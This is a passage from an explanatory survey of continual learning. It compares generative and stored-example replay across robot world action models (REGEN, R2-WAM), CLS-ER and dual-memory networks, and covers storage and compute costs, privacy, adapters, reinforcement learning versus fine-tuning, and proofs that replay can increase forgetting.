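Yue tested these methods on CW10, a sequence of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. The policy's input indicated which task to perform, and 90% of its training examples came from replay. The table shows the average success rate over all ten tasks at the end of the sequence.

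| How the method generates states | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Each from the previous one (CRIL) | 24.0% | 28.4% |
| Separately, at random | 21.2% | 75.0% |
| Separately, one for each step (t-DGR) | 17.4% | 81.9% |

The success rate was 16.4% without protection against forgetting and 97.0% with joint training. With a GAN as the generator, no method helped much, and t-DGR, which relies most on its generator, did worst. With a diffusion model, the ranking reversed and t-DGR did best. Whether replay worked therefore depended on the quality of the generator.

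PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, did as well as t-DGR on this test, with 81.4%. But when data from neighbouring tasks overlapped in time, PackNet fell to 26.9% while t-DGR stayed at 81.7%.

These experiments used no pretrained generator, so replay preserved the skills. The states were fairly easy to generate, though, because each was a list of 39 numbers giving the positions and orientations of objects and how far the gripper was open. Yue found that the diffusion model's quality on old tasks declined only slightly, whereas other researchers had seen quality collapse with images.

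### REGEN and generated robot videos

A world action model predicts both what a robot should do next and what its cameras will then see. Developers usually build one from a pretrained video generator. Since it can predict the results of its own actions, it can in principle generate entire demonstrations of old tasks. But it has to learn how scenes develop over time, so replaying unconnected states, as t-DGR does, would not be enough.

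*World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (Govind, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) introduced REGEN, a method that keeps the written instructions for the old tasks but none of their demonstrations.

1. The model receives an old instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and real camera images from the new task.
2. It predicts the next 16 actions and the camera images that would follow them.
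3. It takes the predicted images as its next input and continues.
4. It stops when its own estimate of progress indicates that the task is complete, or at a maximum length.
5. The model trains on ten such trajectories for each old task, together with the new demonstrations.

Predicting 16 steps ahead shortens the chain of predictions, so the image at step 200 is 12 predictions away from a real one rather than 200. But each prediction is much harder than predicting 39 numbers.

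Govind and colleagues tested REGEN on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks in groups of ten. The model first learned six tasks together and then four more, one at a time. The table shows how much the model's success on a task fell from its initial level, averaged over later stages. In simulator replay, the old policy repeated its tasks in the simulator, which supplied correct images.

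| Tasks differ in | No protection | REGEN | Simulator replay | Stored demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 82.6% | 26.1% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Goal | 100% | 44.9% | 15.4% | 7.2% |
| Spatial arrangement | 99.8% | 17.6% | 0.0% | −0.3% |

Elsewhere the paper gives REGEN's loss on the goal tasks as 38.7%. For the spatial tasks, REGEN started from the old tasks' object arrangements because the new task's scene might not contain the right objects. On a real robot with three tasks, REGEN reduced the loss from 96.3% to 60.5%, based on only ten trials per policy.

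Simulator replay nearly eliminated forgetting on two of the three groups. The old policy's behaviour was therefore good enough to learn from, and most of REGEN's remaining losses must come from generating the trajectories. Govind and colleagues say the main bottleneck is that images degrade over long generated sequences, in which the model reuses its own blurred images as input. The images also got worse from one stage of training to the next, as expected of a generator that trains on its own output.

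The actions were also unreliable. In the first stage, 83% of the generated videos showed the task succeeding, but only 42% of the trajectories succeeded when the simulator carried out their actions. A policy trained on the failed trajectories would learn actions that do not produce the result shown in the video.

### R2-WAM and the selection of generated trajectories

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this mismatch with R2-WAM, a method that checks trajectories before replaying them. R2-WAM uses a different world action model, which generates even the first image from the instruction.

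After learning each task, the model generates 40 trajectories of it. A vision-language model then finds where the task is complete and cuts off the rest. Otherwise, a trajectory might show the robot picking up the bowl again after placing it, and replay would teach the robot to do so. The vision-language model also receives one generated example that a person has marked, and it discards trajectories that never complete the task.

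The system then tests whether the actions match the video. It cannot recreate the old scene, but it has a model of the robot's shape and joints, so it simulates the robot alone carrying out the actions. It compares the simulated motion with the motion in the generated video and keeps the 20 trajectories that match most closely. In a separate test with 400 trajectories, the actions succeeded in 82.5% of the best-matching fifth and 41.2% of the worst-matching fifth.

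The table gives average success in each of four LIBERO groups after ten tasks learned one at a time. The long tasks combine several steps.

| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 11.2% | 21.2% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 12.5% |
| Generated replay, unchecked | 76.1% | 83.1% | 51.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| R2-WAM | 94.0% | 95.5% | 92.2% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
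| Stored demonstrations | 94.0% | 97.3% | 92.8% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

R2-WAM scored within two points of stored demonstrations on average. The gap was largest on the long tasks, where errors have more time to build up. A real robot that learned to make five kinds of sandwich completed 89.5% of the steps with R2-WAM, 91.8% with stored demonstrations and 28.5% with no protection against forgetting.

Checking adds little computing time. On four H200 processors, generating and checking the replay for a task took 18 minutes, while training on the new task took 1.8 hours. The system keeps the 20 trajectories and reuses them in every later stage, so they are not copied repeatedly as REGEN's are. However, storage grows with the number of tasks, as it does with real demonstrations, so the method is useful when the old data are unavailable but not when storage is short.

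Fang and colleagues also compared R2-WAM with a REGEN-style version of their own system on the spatial tasks, where the REGEN-style version reached 68.0% and R2-WAM reached 94.0%. Both versions used the same world action model and cut off trajectories in the same way. They differed in two respects, and an experiment without the motion check helps to separate the effects of the two differences.

| First image | Motion check | Success |
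|---|---|---|
| Generated from the instruction | Yes | 94.0% |
| Generated from the instruction | No | 80.8% |
| Real image of the old task | No | 68.0% |

About half of the 26-point difference thus comes from the motion check. The other half is associated with starting from a real image, which is surprising because a real image should be a better start than a generated one. This second half may be partly chance, since unchecked replay on these tasks varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 8.7 points. No test combined real first images with the motion check.

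The comparison does not test REGEN itself, which uses a different world action model and its own stopping rule. REGEN normally starts from images of the new task, except on the spatial tasks, but Fang and colleagues describe it as always starting from real images of the old task.

The model was tested separately on choosing the right actions given real video of an old task, and on predicting the video given the real actions. After fine-tuning without protection against forgetting, it kept 8% of its initial score for actions and 78% for video. After the last task, it could still generate a fluent video of the first one, but the actions it produced no longer worked.

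The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the action score is a success rate, which can fall to zero, while the video score is on a logarithmic scale, where even a poor prediction scores above zero. If the initial video score were 25 decibels, keeping 78% of it would mean the squared error had become about 3.5 times as large. Still, the fluent videos support the conclusion that the model forgot actions far more than appearances.

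This fits with what each part of the model learned beforehand. Pretraining on video had already taught the model how hands, bowls and plates look and move, and fine-tuning on a few tasks did not erase that. It learned which motor commands this robot needs in a given scene largely from the tasks themselves, and it retained that only with replay. More pretraining on robot data may help a little. Govind and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a policy pretrained on large robot data sets, on the LIBERO goal tasks without replay. It lost 88% of its initial success on earlier tasks, compared with 100% for their world action model.

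## Comparison with stored examples and other ways to limit forgetting

Under the same conditions, replaying stored examples usually works at least as well as replaying generated ones, as it did in tests of Cook and colleagues' Hopfield network and of R2-WAM. A generator is therefore mainly useful for replacing data that the learner cannot keep.

A second memory's contribution depends on the rest of the system. Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2022), in *Learning Fast, Learning Slow*, added one to a method that stores examples and called the result CLS-ER. Moon and Cho (2026), in *Expandable and Differentiable Dual Memories with Orthogonal Regularization for Exemplar-free Continual Learning*, used two memories and no replay. With these, there are five designs to compare.

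| Design | Example | What it keeps from old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One memory, generated samples | Deep generative replay | A generator and a solver |
| Two memories, generated samples | Kamra and colleagues' dual memory network | Small and large generator-solver pairs |
| One memory, stored examples | Experience replay (ER) | Real examples |
| Two memories, stored examples | CLS-ER | Real examples and two averaged networks |
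| Two memories, no replay | Moon and Cho's network | Frozen memory slots and the previous network |

The published results cannot be used to rank the five designs because they come from different networks, data and training schedules. Experiments that add or remove a single part of a design are more useful. When Kamra and colleagues used generated samples, their second memory helped on two task sequences and hurt on two others.

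### CLS-ER: a buffer and two averaged networks

CLS-ER keeps a small buffer of real examples, which Arani and colleagues call the episodic memory, and three copies of the network. One copy, the working model, trains by gradient descent. The other two, the plastic and stable models, are running averages of its weights and form the semantic memory.

The buffer has a fixed size and can be filled without knowing where one task ends and the next begins. Once it is full, the nth example enters with probability B/n, where B is the buffer's size, and replaces a randomly chosen stored example. With a buffer of 500, the 10,000th image has a 5% chance of entering, and each earlier image has the same chance of still being stored after that step.

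Each training step works as follows:

1. The working model receives new images and a random batch from the buffer.
2. Both averaged models score the buffer images. For each image, the system keeps the scores of whichever model gives the true class a higher probability.
3. The working model trains on its classification error for all the images, plus λ times the mean squared difference between its own scores on the buffer images and the kept ones. This second term is the consistency loss.
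4. Each averaged model updates with its own probability r, by the rule θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_working.

With α = 0.999, an average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates. If r is 0.1, those updates cover about 10,000 training steps. The stable model is updated less often than the plastic one, so its average reaches further back in training. The stable model is used to make predictions at test time.

The table shows average accuracy in the class-incremental setting on five tasks from CIFAR-10 and ten from Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. DER++ stores each example with the scores the network gave it at the time. Mean-ER is CLS-ER with one averaged network instead of two.

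| Method | CIFAR-10, 200 stored | CIFAR-10, 500 | CIFAR-10, 5,120 | Tiny-ImageNet, 200 stored | Tiny-ImageNet, 500 | Tiny-ImageNet, 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 44.79% | 57.74% | 82.47% | 8.49% | 9.99% | 27.40% |
| DER++ | 64.88% | 72.70% | 85.24% | 10.96% | 19.38% | 39.02% |
| Mean-ER | 61.88% | 70.40% | 84.84% | 17.68% | 24.97% | 45.69% |
| CLS-ER | 66.19% | 75.22% | 86.78% | 23.47% | 31.03% | 46.74% |

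Joint training reached 92.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 59.99% on Tiny-ImageNet. Adding one averaged network and its consistency loss to ER raised accuracy by 2 to 18 points, and adding a second averaged network raised it by another 1 to 6. The second network helped least with the largest buffer.

Much of CLS-ER's improvement over ER comes from making predictions with averaged weights. With 500 stored CIFAR-10 images, its working model scored 63.09%, only five points above ER, while its stable model, which uses the averaged weights, scored 75.22%.

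The stable model is also slow to learn. On Tiny-ImageNet with 500 stored images, it ended with 28.2% accuracy on the newest task, against 79.9% for the working model, although it did better on the first task (24.2% against 8.5%). Its accuracy on the ninth task rose from 28.9% to 52.8% while the network was learning the tenth, because the average was still catching up. Backward transfer would count that rise as an improvement on an old task, which makes this method look better than it is.

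Other systems also divide stored data between two memories. *Online Task Free Continual Learning via Dynamic Expansionable Memory Distribution* describes a fast store for recent images and a slow one made of many small buffers. An image unlike everything in the slow store starts a new buffer, and other images join the most similar buffer if it has room. When space runs out, the system first discards images from the fast store, then deletes one of the two most similar buffers.

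*Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) presents a language model with a store of recent text and a long-term sample of older text. The model trained on web text, then Wikipedia articles, then mathematics problems, and replayed more when measured forgetting increased. Removing the hippocampus-inspired module increased forgetting more than any other change. That module contains both text stores and a separate retrieval memory, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of having two stores.

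### Moon and Cho: two memories without replay

Moon and Cho place two memories inside an image network, one for learning features that all tasks can share and one for learning features specific to each task. Neither is faster than the other, so this division differs from the one between recent and old tasks.

Each memory is a list of slots, and each slot has a key k and a value v. For a feature vector h from the network, slot j receives the weight

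wⱼ = exp(kⱼ·h) / Σᵢ exp(kᵢ·h)

and the memory passes on Σ wⱼvⱼ in place of h. After each task, the system freezes the slots that changed most during it and adds the same number of new ones. The share of trainable slots that it freezes equals the newest task's share of all classes so far.

Suppose a memory starts with 1,000 slots and all tasks have equally many classes. The system freezes all 1,000 slots after the first task, 500 after the second and 333 after the third. By the tenth task, the memory has about 3,800 slots, of which 1,000 are still trainable. The memory keeps growing, though more slowly with each task, which contradicts the paper's statement that the computation per step stays constant because the memory's size is fixed.

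Two extra losses protect old knowledge. One pushes new task-specific slots to be orthogonal to the frozen ones. The other keeps the pattern of slot weights for the new task's images similar to the pattern the previous network produces for them. The new network is also trained to match the previous network's outputs on those images, as in the method Learning without Forgetting.

The system's final accuracy in the class-incremental setting was 55.13% on CIFAR-10, 37.24% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks and 30.11% on Tiny-ImageNet in ten tasks. Joint training reached 83.38%, 70.44% and 59.99%. The system beat all 14 methods in the comparison, including DualNet, which has two memories and 500 stored examples and scored 41.69%, 28.96% and 24.48%. PEC came within three percentage points of the system on CIFAR-10, with 52.19%.

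The comparison omits CLS-ER, so these figures do not show whether the system is better or worse than CLS-ER. The two papers' results cannot be compared directly either, because their joint-training results on CIFAR-10 differ by nearly nine points, so their training conditions must differ. The experiments also do not show what the second memory adds. Moon and Cho removed the extra losses, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 32.47%, but did not test the network with only one of its memories.

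### Storage and computing cost

An uncompressed CIFAR photograph, with 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, takes 3,072 bytes, as much space as 768 weights of 32 bits each.

| CIFAR images | Size | Weights in the same space |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 MB | 0.4 million |
| 2,000 | 6.1 MB | 1.5 million |
| 5,120 | 15.7 MB | 3.9 million |
| 50,000 (the CIFAR-100 training set) | 153.6 MB | 38.4 million |

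A generator with more than 38 million weights therefore takes up more memory than all the data it replaces. If the system also keeps a frozen copy of the old generator during training, the limit for each generator drops to 19 million weights. 16-bit weights would double these limits, and compressing the images would lower them.

Generators take up less space relative to stored examples when the images are larger. An uncompressed photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 150,528 bytes, so a generator with a billion weights needs as much space as about 26,600 such photographs, far less than a set of a million would need.

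The second memory in CLS-ER also takes up space. Its two averaged copies of ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights each, take roughly 90 MB, as much as 29,000 CIFAR images. Plain ER with 5,120 images takes 16 MB and scores seven points higher on CIFAR-10 than CLS-ER with 500 images, so storing more images is the better use of space for that data set. On Tiny-ImageNet, whose images are four times as large, CLS-ER with 500 images beats ER with 5,120 but still uses more space. Moon and Cho's system stores no images but keeps a second copy of its network, which takes about 45 MB.

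We can also roughly estimate the difference in computation. If one forward pass of an image through a network takes 1 unit, a training step on an image takes 3, because the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass. We assume that the generator and solver require equal computation.

| Work for one new and one replayed image | Stored examples | VAE replay | Diffusion replay, 50 steps |
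|---|---|---|---|
| Train the solver | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Train the generator | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Generate the old image | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Label it with the old solver | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 63 |

VAE replay thus takes a little over twice as long as replaying stored examples, and diffusion replay takes about ten times as long. A system can save time by generating its samples once per task and reusing them, but then it has to store them. For the tenth task of CIFAR-100, 45,000 generated images would take up 138 MB, nearly as much as the original training set.

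### Whether generated data protects privacy

The usual argument for generative replay is that the system can delete people's data after training. Li and colleagues note that storing raw images raises privacy concerns and that data regulations often prohibit keeping users' data for long. A generator satisfies a rule that forbids only storing the original files.

Replacing stored examples with a generator does not necessarily keep their contents private. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues recovered over a thousand training examples, including photographs of individual people, by generating many images and filtering them. They also found diffusion models much less private than GANs, so the generators that give the best replay may also reveal the most training data.

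Continual learning could make this worse because a generator often trains many times on a small data set. If it reproduces someone's photograph during replay, the next generator trains on the copy. Generative replay can also make deletion harder, since removing one person's images from a generator means changing its weights. An operator can delete the images from a buffer directly, although the solver may still retain information from them.

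Retention and privacy conflict most over rare examples. A generator that drops unusual cases reveals less about the people in them, but the solver also forgets those cases. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained model, offers a formal guarantee but usually reduces quality. Without such a guarantee or a test for copied examples, a system that stores no data could still reveal what it was trained on.

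### Pretrained features, adapters and weight penalties

Li and colleagues' 2025 benchmark compares replay of stored images with several alternatives, but not with generative replay. The table gives final accuracy in three of the benchmark's tests. In the first, the network saw each CIFAR-100 image once. The other two used 50 classes from five data sets of digits, letters, clothing and photographs. One presented the data sets one at a time, and the other shuffled all the classes, so that a task might contain both a digit and a dog.

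| Method | Approach | CIFAR-100, seen once | One data set at a time | Classes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Weight penalty | 5.27% | 26.24% | 28.70% |
| Learning without forgetting | Old outputs on new images | 9.22% | 39.79% | 54.86% |
| iCaRL | Stored images | 16.16% | 81.18% | 81.79% |
| ER-ACE | Stored images | 24.71% | 85.85% | 82.69% |
| InfLoRA | Adapters on a pretrained network | 82.96% | 83.67% | 57.13% |
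| RanPAC | Pretrained features, simple classifier | 88.14% | 87.10% | 58.02% |

Adapters are small trainable additions to a network whose original weights stay frozen. RanPAC passes pretrained features through a fixed random layer and then classifies them.

On CIFAR-100, the methods with pretrained networks scored nearly 60 points higher than the replay methods. The pretrained networks started with features learned from a large image collection, while the replay methods had to learn features from scratch in a single pass. The gap is therefore due far more to pretraining than to any weakness of replay.

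Shuffling the classes reversed the ranking. RanPAC lost 29 points and InfLoRA 27, while the two replay methods changed by three points or less and finished well ahead. Li and colleagues suggest that RanPAC's fixed layer cannot separate such different classes within one task. This explanation is incomplete, because the final classifier has to separate the same 50 classes in both tests. Still, the result is a reason not to judge pretrained methods only on tasks made of similar classes.

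The benchmark also compared methods by the memory they need beyond the main network. RanPAC reached 90.59% on CIFAR-100 with 16 MB. The 16 MB excludes its pretrained network, whose roughly 86 million weights take more space than two copies of the CIFAR-100 training set. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB. With 100 MB, the learner can keep most of its old data, since that is enough for about 32,500 images, or nearly two-thirds of the training set.

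Adapters alone do not prevent forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, a common kind of adapter, on a language model with 205 million weights. After training on mathematical text, the LoRA version learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old than the fully fine-tuned version. The original weights were frozen, but the adapters still changed the model's output.

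### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually adapt a language model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much forgetting each method causes. They trained a language model with three billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal performance on the new task.

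Reinforcement learning left performance on older benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much more forgetting of old skills, especially after training on mathematics. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning across several tasks and models.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to how much each method changes the model's answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and trained models' answers. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models.

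The image network had to label digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. If the original network gives an image a 60% chance of being a 4, 20% of being an 8 and 20% of being a 9, the closest distribution with only even answers keeps the 3 to 1 ratio between 4 and 8, at 75% and 25%. Labelling every even digit "0" is equally correct but requires a much larger change. Reinforcement learning tends towards nearby solutions because it can only reward answers that the model already gives.

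When Shenfeld and colleagues used the closest correct distribution as the labels, supervised fine-tuning forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers used in training, not from reinforcement itself. However, if a new task needs answers that the model almost never produces, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

A model trained with reinforcement learning can also forget what it learned earlier in the same run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes models that swing between learning solutions and losing them. Replaying successful attempts reduced these swings and sped up early learning. Compared with a penalty on divergence from the original model, replay led to larger gains and less permanent loss, even at twice the learning rate.

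*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains why a little replay can make a large difference. If an old behaviour makes up 0.1% of a model's answers, a batch of 64 answers has a 94% chance of containing no examples of it, so nothing in that training step protects the behaviour. If replay supplies 5% of the samples, the chance falls below 4%. Weighting the samples to correct for the extra old examples leaves the training objective unchanged.

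### When replay helps and when it hurts

Replay is equivalent to joint training if it reproduces the whole distribution of old data. Replaying a few examples is not guaranteed to match joint training, even if they are real and correctly labelled. Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Replay Can Provably Increase Forgetting* that replaying some examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none.

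Three examples are enough to make their argument. In this version, which uses invented numbers, a linear model has three weights that start at zero. Task A has two inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), both with target 0, so the model already solves it. Task B has one input, (0, 1, 0), with target 1.

| Replayed from task A | Final weights | Squared error, first A input | Squared error, second A input |
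|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.44 |
| Second input | (−0.8, 1, −0.4) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Both inputs | (0, 1, −2) | 0 | 0 |

Task B's input overlaps with the second input of task A but not the first. Replaying only the second input corrects the error on that input but increases the error on the first, so the total error rises from 0.44 to 0.64. Replaying both inputs eliminates forgetting.

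Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that replaying randomly chosen examples can increase forgetting on average for some pairs of tasks. In their linear model, replay causes no forgetting if there would be none without it. With random targets, it also doesn't increase forgetting on average if the directions left free by the two tasks are more than 45 degrees apart. They found cases where replay increased forgetting in neural networks too, including one with MNIST digits. These results show why a small buffer can fail even when its data contain no errors, but they don't mean that replay usually hurts.

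Even keeping all the old data does not guarantee that a network will remember earlier tasks. Ding, Xu and Ji (2026), in *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning*, analysed a simple network that retrains on every earlier task. Each example contains a useful signal and random noise. If the noise from later tasks outweighs the signal for an early one, the network memorises noise and forgets that task. If later tasks share enough signal with the early one, replay can instead enable the network to learn it well after first learning it badly. The analysis supports learning tasks with strong signals first, though a continual learner rarely chooses the order.

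Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) found in *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting* that networks are less likely to forget examples they learned quickly, and that the mix of quickly and slowly learned examples stored for replay significantly affects forgetting. Earlier work discussed in *Rehearsal revealed* found that even when a network memorised a small set of stored examples perfectly, replaying them still improved its performance on other old examples.

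Replay cannot add capacity to a full network. *Forgetting in Language Models* tested this with a model of six million weights, first trained on English. After English training on 20 words or word pieces per weight, the model could learn Spanish with replay and keep its English. After 17,000 per weight, it could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

The form of the replay loss can matter as much as the text. In another test, a Llama model learned a hardware language while replaying text from a different model's training data. Training it to predict that text increased forgetting, probably because the text was itself new to the model. Training it only to keep its original predictions on the same text almost eliminated forgetting. This is a stronger form of the advantage of soft targets over hard labels, and it suggests that imperfect replay data is safer for matching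 the new model's predictions to the old model's than for training the model to imitate the data itself.

*Forget Forgetting* (2025) reports that large replay buffers reduce forgetting but make it harder for the model to learn new tasks. *Replay on Demand* (2026) therefore adjusts the amount of replay during training, based on how far the model's loss on replay data has risen above its original level. The method greatly reduced forgetting even with substitute data, but if the replay data leaves out a skill, the model can lose that skill without triggering more replay.
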